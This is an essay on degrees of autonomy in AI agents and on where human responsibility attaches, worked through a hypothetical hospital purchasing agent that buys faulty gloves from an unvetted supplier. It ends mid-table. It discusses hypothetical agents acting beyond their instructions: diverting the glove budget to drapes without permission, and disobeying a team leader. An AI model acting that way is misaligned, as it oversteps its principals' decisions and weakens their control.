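# Degrees of Autonomy in AI Agents and Where Human Responsibility Attaches

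## What autonomy and responsibility mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a catalogue, changing a database or placing an order, and that chooses at least some of those actions itself. Computer scientists have written about autonomous agents since the 1990s. Most of the agents that businesses now use for programming, customer service, sales and finance are built on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. A person who gives work to such an agent does not choose every step. The agent's autonomy is how much it decides for itself, and responsibility concerns which people must answer for what it does.

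"Autonomy" and "responsibility" each have several meanings. People who disagree about whether anyone is responsible for an autonomous agent's actions may only be using the words differently, so they need to clarify what they mean before trying to resolve the disagreement.

### What an AI agent is

No definition of an agent is generally accepted. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions that computer scientists have proposed, some of them very broad. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition covers any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time in pursuit of its own agenda. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, pointed out that this includes a thermostat but not a payroll program.

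A narrower description fits the systems now in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs or sending messages to other agents. The language model itself can only produce text. Ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, reads that text and carries out the actions it specifies. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is all the code and configuration that is not the model.

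An agent works in a loop, which *SkVM* (2026) describes step by step. The agent receives a task, reasons about what to do, and issues a tool call, such as a request to read a file. It then reasons again using the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. A system without this loop answers once and stops, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classes it as a generator rather than an agent.

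The system prompt gives the agent standing instructions that set its role and limits, and the task prompt states the current goal and what would count as success. The tools determine what the agent can do, so a model without a tool for placing orders cannot place one. The harness may also contain an approval gate, which holds a proposed action until a person accepts it. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the setting.

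According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the harness determines which actions the model can take. The people who write and configure the harness are often not the people who trained the model. "The agent decided" usually means that the model proposed an action and the harness, as someone had configured it, allowed it.

### The hospital's purchasing agent

Developers train or build an agent, deployers put it into service, and users give it tasks. One company may do all three. The agent's principal is the person or body that it acts for and that can instruct it.

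A software company, the developer, trained a model and built a harness for purchasing departments. The harness has tools for reading stock records, searching suppliers' catalogues and placing orders. It also has a setting that restricts orders to a list of approved suppliers. The company ships the product with that setting off, and the manual explains how to turn it on.

A hospital, which is both the deployer and the principal, connected the agent to its stock database and purchasing account. Its procurement office wrote standing instructions to buy medical supplies that meet the stated specification, at a reasonable price and in time. The office set an approval gate for orders above 10,000 euros but left the supplier restriction off. A written hospital rule requires staff to vet a new supplier before the first order, but nobody copied it into the agent's instructions.

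The user, a supply manager in the surgical department, gave the agent one task: keep surgical gloves in stock.

Some months later the usual supplier announced a three-week delay. The hospital had enough stock for six days. The agent searched the catalogues and found a supplier the hospital had never used, whose listing matched the specification and promised delivery in two days. It ordered gloves for 8,000 euros. Because the sum was below the threshold, the harness placed the order without asking anyone. The supply manager could have seen the order in the log and cancelled it, but she did not open the log that week. The gloves were worse than their listing claimed. Several tore during an operation, and the patient developed an infection.

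The patient had no say in any of this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes affected people like the patient from the principal, who grants the agent its objective and authority, and from the human operator, who approves, monitors or takes over on the principal's behalf. The hospital had not assigned anyone to be the operator for orders below 10,000 euros, unless the log gave the supply manager that role.

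### Autonomy as a relation

We can say whether the purchasing agent was autonomous only after specifying what it was autonomous about and from whom. Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995) claimed in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* that autonomy is a relational concept. He and his colleague Rino Falcone gave the relation three places, which Sanchis restates as a triplet (X, Y, B), meaning the autonomy of agent X from agent Y about goal B. Here, we say that *x* is autonomous about a matter *μ* with respect to *y* to the extent that *x* settles *μ* without *y* settling it.

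The same agent can have different degrees of autonomy on the same day, depending on the decision and the other party. The purchasing agent was autonomous from the supply manager, the procurement office and the software company in choosing a glove supplier, since none of them made that choice. It had no autonomy from the supply manager in deciding whether the department needed gloves, because the manager had told it that the department did. For an order of 12,000 euros, it would have had little autonomy from the hospital, whose staff would have had to approve the order, but a good deal from the developer, who sees no orders. Autonomy also depends on circumstances: in Castelfranchi (2011), *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, an agent can be autonomous from another in one context but not in the next. If the usual supplier had delivered on time, the purchasing agent would have had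 much less to decide.

Sanchis argues for breaking autonomy up in this way because treating it as a property of the whole agent causes problems. Under a common 1990s definition, an agent is autonomous if it acts without direct intervention by others and controls its own actions and internal state. Humans do not fully control their internal states or actions, yet nobody concludes that they lack autonomy altogether.

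Sanchis's own solution, however, leaves out the other party. He considers an agent autonomous about an attribute such as mobility if it can choose non-deterministically among several ways of using that attribute and can change its choice while running. He built a program that moved between Linux machines, where a random draw could override the route selected by a fixed rule. His definition describes a real feature of the program but helps little with responsibility. If the purchasing agent had picked its supplier at random, we would still want to know who else could have made the choice and did not.

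A matter is usually left to an agent through delegation. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, write a delegated task as a pair *x* = (*α*, *g*), where *α* is an action and *g* is the state of the world it should bring about. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely and the agent only executes it. In open delegation, the client leaves part of the task unspecified, often by naming *g* but not *α*. "Keep surgical gloves in stock" is a fairly pure example of open delegation. A client who delegates a result in this way also delegates the decisions needed to reach it, and Falcone and Castelfranchi call the agent's share of those decisions its discretion. The decisions may concern single steps, a whole plan or, in other settings, the goals themselves and the concerns behind them.

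On their account, the agent's autonomy from the client grows as the client specifies the task less, leaves more decisions to the agent, and gives up more of the checking. The client may keep the checking, hand it to the agent or a third party, or let it lapse. The hospital kept it for orders above 10,000 euros. For smaller orders, it is hard to say whether the hospital had let the checking lapse or had handed it to the supply manager by giving her a log to read.

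Open delegation is not necessarily careless. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress that clients often cannot specify the task, because carrying it out requires local and recent knowledge that they lack. The supply manager could not have written down in advance what to do about every late delivery.

Other writers define autonomy differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. This fixes *y* as the user, so it leaves out the procurement office, which was not the user but shaped the glove order more than the supply manager did. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a far stricter test, under which an agent is autonomous only when no principal retains authority over it. It treats a self-driving car as delegated if the owner chose the destination and can override the trip. By that test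 the purchasing agent had no autonomy, because the hospital could have overruled it. The power to overrule may well matter for responsibility, but it is a separate fact from who made the choice. The relational form lets us record both facts here, that the hospital had the power to choose the supplier and that it did not use it.

Autonomy in this sense is also different from capability, which is what an agent is able to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel somewhat conflate the two when they explain autonomy as a *capacity* to act without external direction or control. When a Claude Code user turns off the approval of each action, the model gets no better at programming, but it decides more without the user. Anthropic concluded from its usage data that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. A system with little capability can also have a great deal of autonomy, as a crude thermostat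 does over the heating when nobody checks it.

The kinds of autonomy described so far differ even more from the autonomy that philosophers ascribe to persons. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, warn that engineers use the word descriptively, while people who apply it to human life use it normatively. A robot that works without remote control is autonomous in the engineer's sense, but it is not necessarily free in Kant's sense. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Autonomie*, divides human autonomy into three abilities: to find out something about oneself, to assess it, and to change it if need be. A person uses these abilities to make an opinion or an action her own, and only then, on his account, can others hold her responsible for it, praise her or blame her. This kind of autonomy presupposes a self that others owe respect. Whether an artificial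 agent could ever have such a self is disputed, but choosing a glove supplier unsupervised is not evidence that an agent has one.

### Five senses of responsibility

Funk and Coeckelbergh ask who is responsible when a risky robot fails and causes damage, the robot, the user, the engineer or the seller. All four answers can be right at once, because "responsible" has at least five senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in the 1960s with the example of a sea captain who was responsible for his ship's safety, got drunk, and was responsible for its loss. The first "responsible" refers to a duty, and the second to something closer to cause or fault.

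The weakest sense of responsibility is causal contribution, which means that someone or something helped bring about an outcome. A storm can be responsible for a shipwreck in this sense. The agent, the hospital, the software company, both suppliers and the nurse who put the boxes on the shelf all contributed to the patient's infection.

The duty of a role is forward-looking. It covers what a person must take care of because of her position, whether or not anything goes wrong. Vetting suppliers was such a duty at the hospital. The written rule assigned it to staff, but it is unclear whose duty it became once software began choosing the suppliers.

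Answerability means owing others an explanation and a response, whether or not one is at fault. A hospital director may have to explain to the patient what happened and put it right, even if she had never heard of the order. Someone has to be answerable even if an inquiry later finds that everyone acted reasonably.

When most people ask whose fault something was, they are asking who is blameworthy. A person is blameworthy if she deserves blame, which is harder to establish than causal contribution or answerability.

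Someone who is liable can be legally required to pay compensation or be punished. Liability often follows from fault but can arise without it. Many legal systems require the maker of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes even if the maker took all reasonable care.

Blame usually requires both control and knowledge. These conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused what people do under force or in ignorance. The control condition requires that the person could have done the act or left it undone, or could at least have influenced what happened. The knowledge condition requires that she knew what she was doing and what it involved. A driver who loses control because he is drunk is still to blame, because he had control when he started drinking. Ignorance excuses only if it is not the person's own fault, so the knowledge condition also covers what she should have known.

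These conditions are hard to apply to the glove case. The supply manager could have cancelled the order, but she did not know that it existed. Whether she should have known depends partly on whether reading the log was part of her job, and nobody had told her whether it was. It also depends on whether a person with a full day's work could have made effective use of the log. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Treating the cancel button next to an unread log entry as proof that she had control seems to be an example of that error.

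The procurement office had a different kind of control, since it could have switched on the supplier restriction months earlier. It knew the vetting rule. It did not know that the usual supplier would fail or what the agent would do then, though late deliveries are not unusual. The software company chose the default setting and could foresee that some customers would leave it unchanged, but it knew nothing about this hospital or its rule. The new supplier knew, or should have known, what its gloves were like, and it may deserve a large share of the blame. That does not clear the others, because vetting is meant to catch suppliers like this one.

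That leaves the agent, which had the search results and placed the order. If Gottschalk-Mazouz is right about what blame presupposes, the agent cannot be blamed. No person at the hospital or the software company both knew about this order and could have stopped it.

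## The four levels at which an agent can decide

An agent can decide how to act, how to plan, what to aim at or what to care about, and people can decide any of these for it. The hospital's purchasing agent chose a glove supplier, but people had already decided that it should keep gloves in stock and consider price and delivery time.

An agent has action autonomy when it chooses and executes individual steps within a plan someone else has set. It has plan autonomy when it chooses the means, and their order, for reaching a goal someone else has set. It has goal autonomy when it chooses which outcomes to pursue to serve motives someone else has set. It has motive autonomy when it forms or revises the basic concerns from which its goals derive.

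An agent has autonomy at a given level if it could still decide something differently with everything above that level held fixed. "Could" here means that other people's instructions, settings and rules allow more than one option and the agent's own processing determines which one it takes, so even a fully deterministic program can have autonomy in this sense.

### Actions and plans

Suppose the procurement office had written out a complete procedure: whenever stock falls below ten days' use, order forty boxes of the usual gloves from the usual supplier. The agent could still choose what search terms to use, when to order, and whether to try again if the supplier's website doesn't respond. Freedom to make these choices is action autonomy. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, some action autonomy is unavoidable because an agent has to monitor and adapt its actions as it goes. A script that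 sends the same order every Monday at nine also runs without anyone's involvement, but it has no such choices to make.

The agent in the real glove order had plan autonomy. The goal was fixed, but the agent could have reached it by using another supplier, buying a smaller quantity to cover the delay, or choosing a different glove that met the specification.

If the office had left a list of contingencies, such as "if the usual supplier is more than five days late, order from supplier B", this would not have been plan autonomy. The agent would still have bought from an unusual supplier, but the office would have made the choice. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat an instruction of the form "if *q*, then do *x*" as closed when the client has specified both *q* and *x* completely. They add that finding out whether *q* holds can require planning, in which case the client has left something open.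 For example, "if the usual supplier becomes unreliable, order from supplier B" leaves the agent to work out what counts as unreliable.

### Goals and motives

The agent had no goal autonomy in the glove case. It would have had some if the hospital had told it only to look after the surgical department's interest in safe, punctual and affordable supplies. The hospital would still have set those concerns, but the agent could have decided to build up a reserve of masks, reduce suture waste, or do nothing about gloves for a month.

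An agent can do more than its client asked without having goal autonomy. Suppose the supply manager had planned to reorder surgical gowns the following week, and the agent ordered them along with the gloves. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this overhelp, in which the agent goes beyond the request without changing the client's plan. The manager had already decided to order the gowns, so the agent took over more of her plan but set no new goal.

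In their category of hyper-critical help, by contrast, the agent acts on interests the client overlooked, so it neither carries out the requested action nor fully achieves the requested result. If the agent discovered that the sterile drapes in the storeroom were contaminated and spent the glove money on replacing them, it would be substituting another outcome for the manager's. That is goal autonomy as defined here, even though the agent meant to help and nobody had given it permission.

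Motives are the highest level, so the test there is whether the agent's basic concerns could change without anyone else changing them. The agent would show motive autonomy if, after a year of purchasing, it began to favour suppliers that treat their workers well, even though nobody had asked for this and it didn't improve price, quality or punctuality. The glove example involved no such change.

An agent that only changes its priorities has not revised its concerns. As the stock runs down, it may give more weight to fast delivery and less to price, but if the developer or the hospital wrote the rule that shifts the weights, its concerns have stayed the same. If the procurement office rewrites the standing instructions, the office, not the agent, has revised the concerns. This test does not determine whether concerns that come from training could ever be the agent's own.

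### Where the scheme comes from

The four levels, "action", "plan", "goal" and "motive", combine several older schemes. None of those schemes has levels with these four names, and the same word sometimes means different things in different schemes.

The oldest of these is Castelfranchi's 1995 distinction between executive and motivational autonomy. He was writing about social autonomy, meaning autonomy from other agents, which he treated separately from autonomy from the environment. In his 2011 lecture, he described motivational autonomy as the complete form, in which an agent has its own goals and not just its own way of carrying out someone else's. If there are only two kinds, executive autonomy has to cover everything about the means, including both actions and plans.

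Four years after Castelfranchi drew the distinction, he and Falcone divided autonomy into three kinds. Their 1999 paper narrows executive autonomy to carrying out a plan that the client has completely specified. Planning autonomy lets the agent choose its own plan for a delegated goal, and goal autonomy lets it have or find goals. These kinds correspond closely to the lower three levels here, although Falcone and Castelfranchi mention goal autonomy mainly to exclude it, because their subject is delegation.

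In *A Dynamic Coordination Mechanism Using Adjustable Autonomy* (2007), Van der Vecht, Dignum and colleagues report these three levels and credit Harko Verhagen, whose 2000 doctoral thesis was on the subject, with a fourth, norm autonomy. This report uses a different fourth level, which comes from two computer scientists who wanted to know where goals start.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

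In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) complained that researchers used "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably. They wrote a chain of definitions in Z, a notation based on set theory for specifying software.

The definitions start from two primitives, actions and attributes. An action is a discrete event that changes the state of the environment, and an attribute is a perceivable feature. An object is an entity with a set of actions it can perform and a set of attributes. A coffee cup, for example, can contain liquid and support things, and it is white, stable and made of china.

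Luck and d'Inverno define a goal as a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment, and they represent it as a set of attributes. An agent is an object together with a non-empty set of goals. The goals may belong to someone else, so a cup becomes an agent when a person uses it to hold coffee or weigh down papers, and goes back to being just an object when it stands on the table serving no purpose. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it possesses one.

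If every agent gets its goals from another agent, the chain never ends. They end this chain with motivations. A motivation is any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals, and that affects the outcome of the agent's attempt to satisfy them. Greed, for example, does not describe a state of affairs to be achieved, but it may give someone a reason to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

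An object is an agent if its set of goals, *G*, is not empty. It is an autonomous agent if its set of motivations, *M*, is also not empty. All autonomous agents are therefore agents, and all agents are objects.

Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a robot in a car factory whose motivations are achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates the goal of fitting tyres. When its power runs low, it may replace that goal with recharging its batteries, and when it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. They call the robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

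*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) explains how motivations produce goals, which the 1995 paper did not. Each autonomous agent has a repository *B* of known goals. A function takes the agent's motivations *M*, its current goals *G* and a candidate set of new goals *S* ⊆ *B*, and returns a number for how well satisfying *S* would serve those motivations. The agent adopts the *S* with the highest number, so its goals become *G* ∪ *S*. A second function works the same way for dropping goals.

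The motivations are a fixed range, which Luck and d'Inverno say can be regarded as innate. Each one is a triple ⟨*m*, *v*, *b*⟩, where *m* is the kind of motivation, *v* is its strength, and *b* is whether the strength is constant or can vary. Hunger, for example, grows stronger when the agent goes without food and weaker when it eats, but the agent has no procedure for acquiring a new kind of motivation or getting rid of an old one. Their framework supplies the idea of a level above goals, but what they call an autonomous agent decides nothing at that level, so in the terms used here it has goal autonomy but not motive autonomy.

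Under this scheme, the purchasing agent is an agent because it has the manager's goal, but it is less clear whether it is autonomous. By definition, a motivation both influences how an agent pursues its goals and leads it to generate new ones. The instructions about price and time influence how the purchasing agent pursues its goal, but with a single assigned task they never lead it to generate a new one. If the same software were given the broad instruction to look after the department's supplies, both parts of the definition might apply.

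### Norms or motives at the top

A norm is a rule of conduct for the members of a group, such as the hospital's rule that staff must vet new suppliers. According to van der Vecht and colleagues, an agent with norm autonomy may create its own organisational norms.

Researchers who study how agents work together put norms at the top of their ladders. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) argues that norms are a key element of human social intelligence and so may be essential for artificial agents that collaborate with people. In a group of agents, the decision with the widest effect is who makes the rules. Luck and d'Inverno, by contrast, were asking where a goal comes from, and a rule doesn't answer that question because we can still ask why the agent follows it.

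Both camps can appeal to the origin of the word "autonomy", which comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, take the law to be the agent's own rules for living, and then equate those rules with goals. Norm autonomy is closer to the literal meaning.

But making rules is not the same as forming concerns. Suppose the hospital let the agent write the purchasing rules for every department. The agent would have norm autonomy, yet it might write each rule to serve concerns that the procurement office had fixed. An agent whose concerns had changed might still obey every rule. In his 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi counts norms among the sources of goals that an agent adopts from others, and notes that the agent can violate a norm and needs some motive to follow it. If he is right, a norm influences what an agent does only through a motive, which is a good reason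 to put motives at the top when we want to know where a decision began. Norms still matter for responsibility because people may or may not have given them to the agent. Nobody gave the purchasing agent the vetting rule, so it could not decide whether to follow it.

Van der Vecht and colleagues have a different complaint, that the ladder omits beliefs. They think an agent that does not control its own beliefs can hardly be autonomous. In his doctoral thesis, *Adjustable Autonomy* (2009), van der Vecht therefore defined autonomy as control over external influences on the agent's decision-making. Castelfranchi had also given beliefs a large place in 1995, when he proposed an architecture with a "double filter" against influence, in which an agent checks incoming information for things like relevance and credibility before believing it.

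The objection fits the glove case well, because the agent relied on a listing that the new supplier had written. However, beliefs do not seem to be a fifth level, because a false belief can distort the choice of an action, a plan or a goal. The relational definition of autonomy already covers this kind of influence. The agent was more autonomous from the hospital than from the supplier, because the hospital did not settle the choice and the supplier's own claims largely did.

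### Is every goal a means to something else?

The supply manager wanted gloves so that operations could go ahead, and the hospital wants operations so that patients recover. The agent's goal, "Keep surgical gloves in stock", is therefore a means for the hospital. If every goal is a means to a further goal, the distinction between plan autonomy and goal autonomy seems to depend on how we describe the task.

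In a simulation by van der Vecht and colleagues, one coordinator and four firefighters have to put out several fires. Obedient firefighters go to whichever fire the coordinator names, while disobedient ones ignore the orders and choose among the fires they can see. Putting out a particular fire is a goal for the firefighter but one step in the coordinator's plan for putting out all of them. So a disobedient firefighter is either setting its own goal or choosing its own means to the team's goal, and we can't tell which from its behaviour.

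Autonomy is a relation to another party, so the line between setting a goal and choosing a means depends on what that party has already decided. The objection is correct only about goals considered by themselves. The manager decided that the department should have gloves and left the rest open, so choosing a supplier was planning relative to her. If she had decided only that operations should go ahead, choosing to stock gloves would have been planning too. The firefighter sets a goal relative to a coordinator who wanted to assign the fires, but chooses a means relative to an organisation that only wants them put out.

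A drawback of this answer is that we must name the party before we can say that an agent has goal autonomy, and people can disagree about what that party settled. After the gloves tore, the manager might say that she had asked for safe surgery and that the agent chose a bad means. We can check that against her instructions, but some instructions are too vague to decide the matter. Instructions also do not always take priority. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009) describes a robot that must compare its goal of obeying the team leader with the larger goals that obedience is supposed to serve. If it disobeys for the sake of those larger goals, it has changed the goal the leader set, but only the means to the team's goal.

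The line between goals and motives has a similar weakness. Luck and d'Inverno say that motivations differ in kind from goals because they do not describe states of the environment. That works for greed, but they define their robot's hunger in terms of maintaining its power levels, and "the battery stays charged" describes a state. It seems better to rely on the other feature they mention, that motivations are non-derivative. A motive is then something the agent does not have for the sake of anything else, whether or not we could describe it as a state of the world.

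### Goals that arise from planning

An agent that plans also adopts new goals. To keep gloves in stock, the agent adopted the aim of finding a supplier who could deliver within six days, and no person had set that aim. If adopting an aim is enough for goal autonomy, then every agent that plans has it, and goal autonomy is not a separate level from planning.

Castelfranchi lists planning as one of several sources of goals and calls the goals an agent discovers this way instrumental, meaning that their value derives from the value of the ends they serve. This suggests checking whether a new aim disappears when the original task is cancelled. If the supply manager withdraws the request for gloves and the agent stops searching for fast suppliers, the search was only part of the plan.

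Luck and d'Inverno cite the philosopher Aaron Sloman's observation that an agent can come to value a subgoal as an end because it has lost the information about why it adopted the subgoal. The purchasing agent might keep a note saying "find suppliers with two-day delivery", lose the note that explained the glove shortage, and go on collecting fast suppliers for years. It would then have an aim that no one gave it and that serves no other aim. By the test, this is a small change at the level of motives, though the agent hardly decided what to care about, since the change came from losing a note.

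More ordinarily, choosing a plan can also involve weighing goals. The procurement office did not rank quality, price and delivery time in its instructions, and it did not mention suppliers' track records or how much risk to accept for faster delivery. When the agent chose a fast but unfamiliar supplier, it made that trade-off itself. Castelfranchi describes choice among means as partly a matter of bringing in additional ends to decide between them. The supplier was still a means to the manager's goal, so this remains plan autonomy. But a client who specifies one goal and leaves the competing considerations unranked has delegated the weighing of those considerations as well as the choice of means.

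### The levels need not rise together

An agent that decides at one level does not necessarily decide at the levels below it. Sanchis warned against confusing types of autonomy, such as autonomy of goals and autonomy of plan, with levels of autonomy, which describe how much of it there is. In his terms, the four levels here are types. The word "level" is still useful because motives give rise to goals, goals to plans, and plans to actions, but that order does not show how much the agent decides at each level.

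The hospital could let an agent decide which supplies each department needs, but require it to order them from approved suppliers, by a fixed procedure, with a signature for each purchase. That agent would have considerable goal autonomy and hardly any plan autonomy, the opposite of the actual purchasing agent. The disobedient firefighters resemble the hypothetical agent. They chose their own fires, but the programmers had written the plan they then followed: go to the selected fire, extinguish it when close enough, and wait if no fire is selected.

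An agent can even use autonomy at one level to give it up at another. Luck and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent may generate the goal of submitting to someone else's authority, as people do when they defer to an expert. A single overall score would therefore hide differences between the levels. An autonomy profile, which rates each of the four levels separately, can show that an agent chooses its suppliers freely but does not choose its goals.

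### Does generating one's own goals admit of degrees?

Luck and d'Inverno insisted in 1995 that autonomy is absolute and does not vary with context: "It either exists or it does not." They disagreed with Castelfranchi and with Covrigaru and Lindsay. In 1991, Covrigaru and Lindsay had listed properties that make a system autonomous to some degree, including the type and number of its goals, its complexity and its robustness. *Influence-based autonomy levels in agent Decision-making* (2007) also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how much other agents intervene in a decision.

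Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe later called these the strong view and the weak view. On the strong view, autonomy is the ability to generate one's own goals, which an agent either has or lacks. On the weak view, autonomy is independence from others, which comes in degrees. Their main argument for the strong view is that an agent can depend on others and still be autonomous. For example, someone who needs a co-author to finish a paper has still set the goal of writing it. They concede that independence is a useful approximation in practice and expect the two views to converge.

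The argument shows that independence and goal generation differ, but not that goal generation is all-or-nothing. Luck and colleagues say in a parenthesis that they are ignoring the possibility that it comes in degrees. Their own mechanism suggests that it does, since an agent that selects from a repository of two goals has less to decide than one that selects from ten thousand. The 1995 paper is also inconsistent, since it uses the weak view's criterion when it says that whether a software assistant is autonomous depends partly on its ability to function independently of its user.

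The strong view is also too coarse for questions about responsibility. Suppose the hospital lets the agent set its own stock targets, then requires staff to approve each one. On the strong view, the agent is as autonomous as before, because it still generates goals from its motivations. But staff now decide which of those goals it pursues, and anyone investigating a bad purchase would want to know that.

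Still, the strong view is right that freedom in how to pursue a goal, however great, does not amount to freedom to choose the goal. A sliding scale of independence would miss this distinction. An agent that could buy gloves from any supplier, at any price and without approval, would have a great deal of plan autonomy, but it would still be buying gloves because the supply manager told it to. An agent that could decide once a year which of two departments to restock first would have a little goal autonomy.

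## How autonomy can be measured by degrees

Engineers have rated the autonomy of machines since the 1970s, mostly with numbered levels that run from no autonomy to full autonomy. Although the scales look alike, they measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts the recent scales for AI agents by whether they rate the agent's performance of tasks, the agent's role in working with the user, or the user's role in working with the agent. None of the main scales rates actions, plans, goals and motives separately, so a high rating usually means that the agent is free to choose how to pursue a goal, and only occasionally that it is free to choose the goal itself.

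### Consent and information

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. It concerns a decision that a person and a computer share. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated its ten levels in 2000, roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
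3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Levels 2 to 4 concern who finds the options, levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and levels 7 to 9 concern whether anyone is told what the agent did. For an order of 12,000 euros, the hospital's purchasing agent would have been at level 5, because it would have had to wait for approval. For the 8,000-euro glove order, it was at level 7 or 8, depending on whether a line in a log counts as informing someone. The scale has no level for the supply manager's ability to cancel the order after the agent placed it.

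In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz point out that Sheridan's levels assume the machine is capable and describe a relationship, namely who is responsible for starting, stopping or intervening in what the machine does. The ten levels could apply to any decision, including what a department should aim at, but in practice people apply them to a task that someone has already set. Used this way, they cover action and plan autonomy without distinguishing the two, and they leave out goals and motives. "Decides everything" at level 10 might include goals, but the first nine levels contain no steps towards choosing them.

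The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a similar but shorter scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. It has four degrees, in which the system only makes recommendations, acts if a human approves, acts unless a human stops it, or acts with no human involved. The OECD calls these degrees of "action autonomy", but it uses "action" for what could be a single search or a whole year's purchasing, so its term is broader than the one defined here.

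The 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A system can have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another. The purchasing agent read the stock records, worked out that six days' stock would not cover a three-week delay, chose a supplier and placed the order, so all four functions were highly automated for small orders. For large orders, the first two were still highly automated, but staff had to approve the agent's choice. A single rating would hide the fact that nobody checked the supplier's listing before the agent relied on it for the glove order.

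The four functions are stages that a decision at any of the four levels goes through. An agent that picks its own goals, for example, also gathers information, analyses it, chooses and acts. A complete description would need sixteen ratings, one for each function at each level.

### How much of the driving the car does

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale for cars has become the model for many others, and lawmakers have borrowed it too. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the car has one assisting function, and at level 2 it combines several while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under specified conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

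These levels cover action autonomy, such as steering and braking, and part of plan autonomy, such as deciding when to overtake. They leave out goals because the SAE standard excludes scheduling the trip and choosing the destination from the driving task, so even a level 5 car goes where its passenger tells it to.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE scale to AI agents in general. At A.0 the system can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it performs a single automated task, and at A.2 a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it performs most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it performs all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it performs all tasks without oversight.

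Agents higher on this scale handle a wider range of tasks with less oversight, but the two do not have to go together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, describes an agent that has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised. Its range of tasks suggests A.1 and its lack of supervision suggests A.5. The purchasing agent is a bit like this, since it did little besides buying supplies but did most of that alone.

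Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same autonomy rating, A.3, to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with tools. AlphaGo chooses moves within the rules of a single game, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate each system's generality, the complexity of its goals, and its efficacy, which is its power to affect its surroundings. The two systems differ on all three.

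In the two SAE-style schemes, the goal-complexity scale comes closest to measuring goal autonomy. From GC.1 to GC.4, the agent handles increasingly difficult goals, which it may have to break into subgoals and balance against one another. At GC.5 it can also "generate its own goal structures in an unbounded way". Because the scale combines the difficulty of goals with who sets them, it has no level for an agent that chooses its own simple goals. Chiappetta and Mahari's 2026 test of intentionality, which Lassiter and Bent describe, has a similar problem. Its "volition" score rises from 0 to 3 as a system starts larger plans by itself, but at 4 the system has "endogenous, self-directed agency", which sounds more like having its own goals.

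### What is left for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the role the user plays. At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its work at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes, but may be unable to take control directly. The user is an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5.

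One example of the levels uses the same agent, tools and request throughout. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user decides to search for reports first and look at datasets later, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent draws up the whole plan, and the user may object that data analysis should wait until the research questions are settled. Because the request comes from the user at every level, the agent never sets the goal. The scale measures plan autonomy and action autonomy well, but not goals or motives.

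The top levels are also hard to define exactly. In Lassiter and Bent's summary of level 5, the user can read activity logs but cannot change what the agent does. Safin and Balta (2026) adapt the scale for public administration in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, and their level 5 observer can intervene. The supply manager could read the log and cancel an order, so she was an observer in Safin and Balta's version but not in Lassiter and Bent's. The two versions also differ on level 4. In one, the agent turns to the user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, so if it met none, it could spend the hospital's whole budget without asking. In the other, it waits for approval before any consequential action.

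| Scale | What increases with each level | Action | Plan | Goal | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How little the computer consults or informs the person | Yes | Yes | No | No |
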